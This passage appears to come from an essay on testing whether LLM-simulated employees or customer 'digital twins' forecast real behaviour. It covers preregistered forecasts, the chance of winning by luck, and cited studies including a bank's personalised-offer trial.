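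One success could also be luck, so the test needs repeating with other firms and policies. If a simulation and a rival forecast were equally likely to be closer to the actual outcome, the simulation would be closer in at least seven of eight independent tests only 3.5 percent of the time.

Researchers already collect forecasts to compare with a study's actual results, as in *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* on the Social Science Prediction Platform. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), training a model on some of a study's conditions improved its predictions for the other conditions by 71 percent. A company could similarly train a model on results from two bonus schemes and register its forecast for a third.

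Nobody appears to have published a test in which researchers registered a simulated workforce's forecast before a policy change and then compared it with what the employees did. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on topics such as social norms and ethics. But the experiments' results were already public, and if most of the interventions worked, always predicting success would also have scored well.

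The nearest commercial test, described by Nordqvist (2026) in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, involved about 330,000 bank customers. The bank compared its usual messages with a process that used digital twins to personalise offers. Response rates rose for two kinds of financial offer, but the comparison does not isolate the AI's contribution. The customers also decided separately whether to accept an offer, whereas an employee's decision to help depends partly on what colleagues do.
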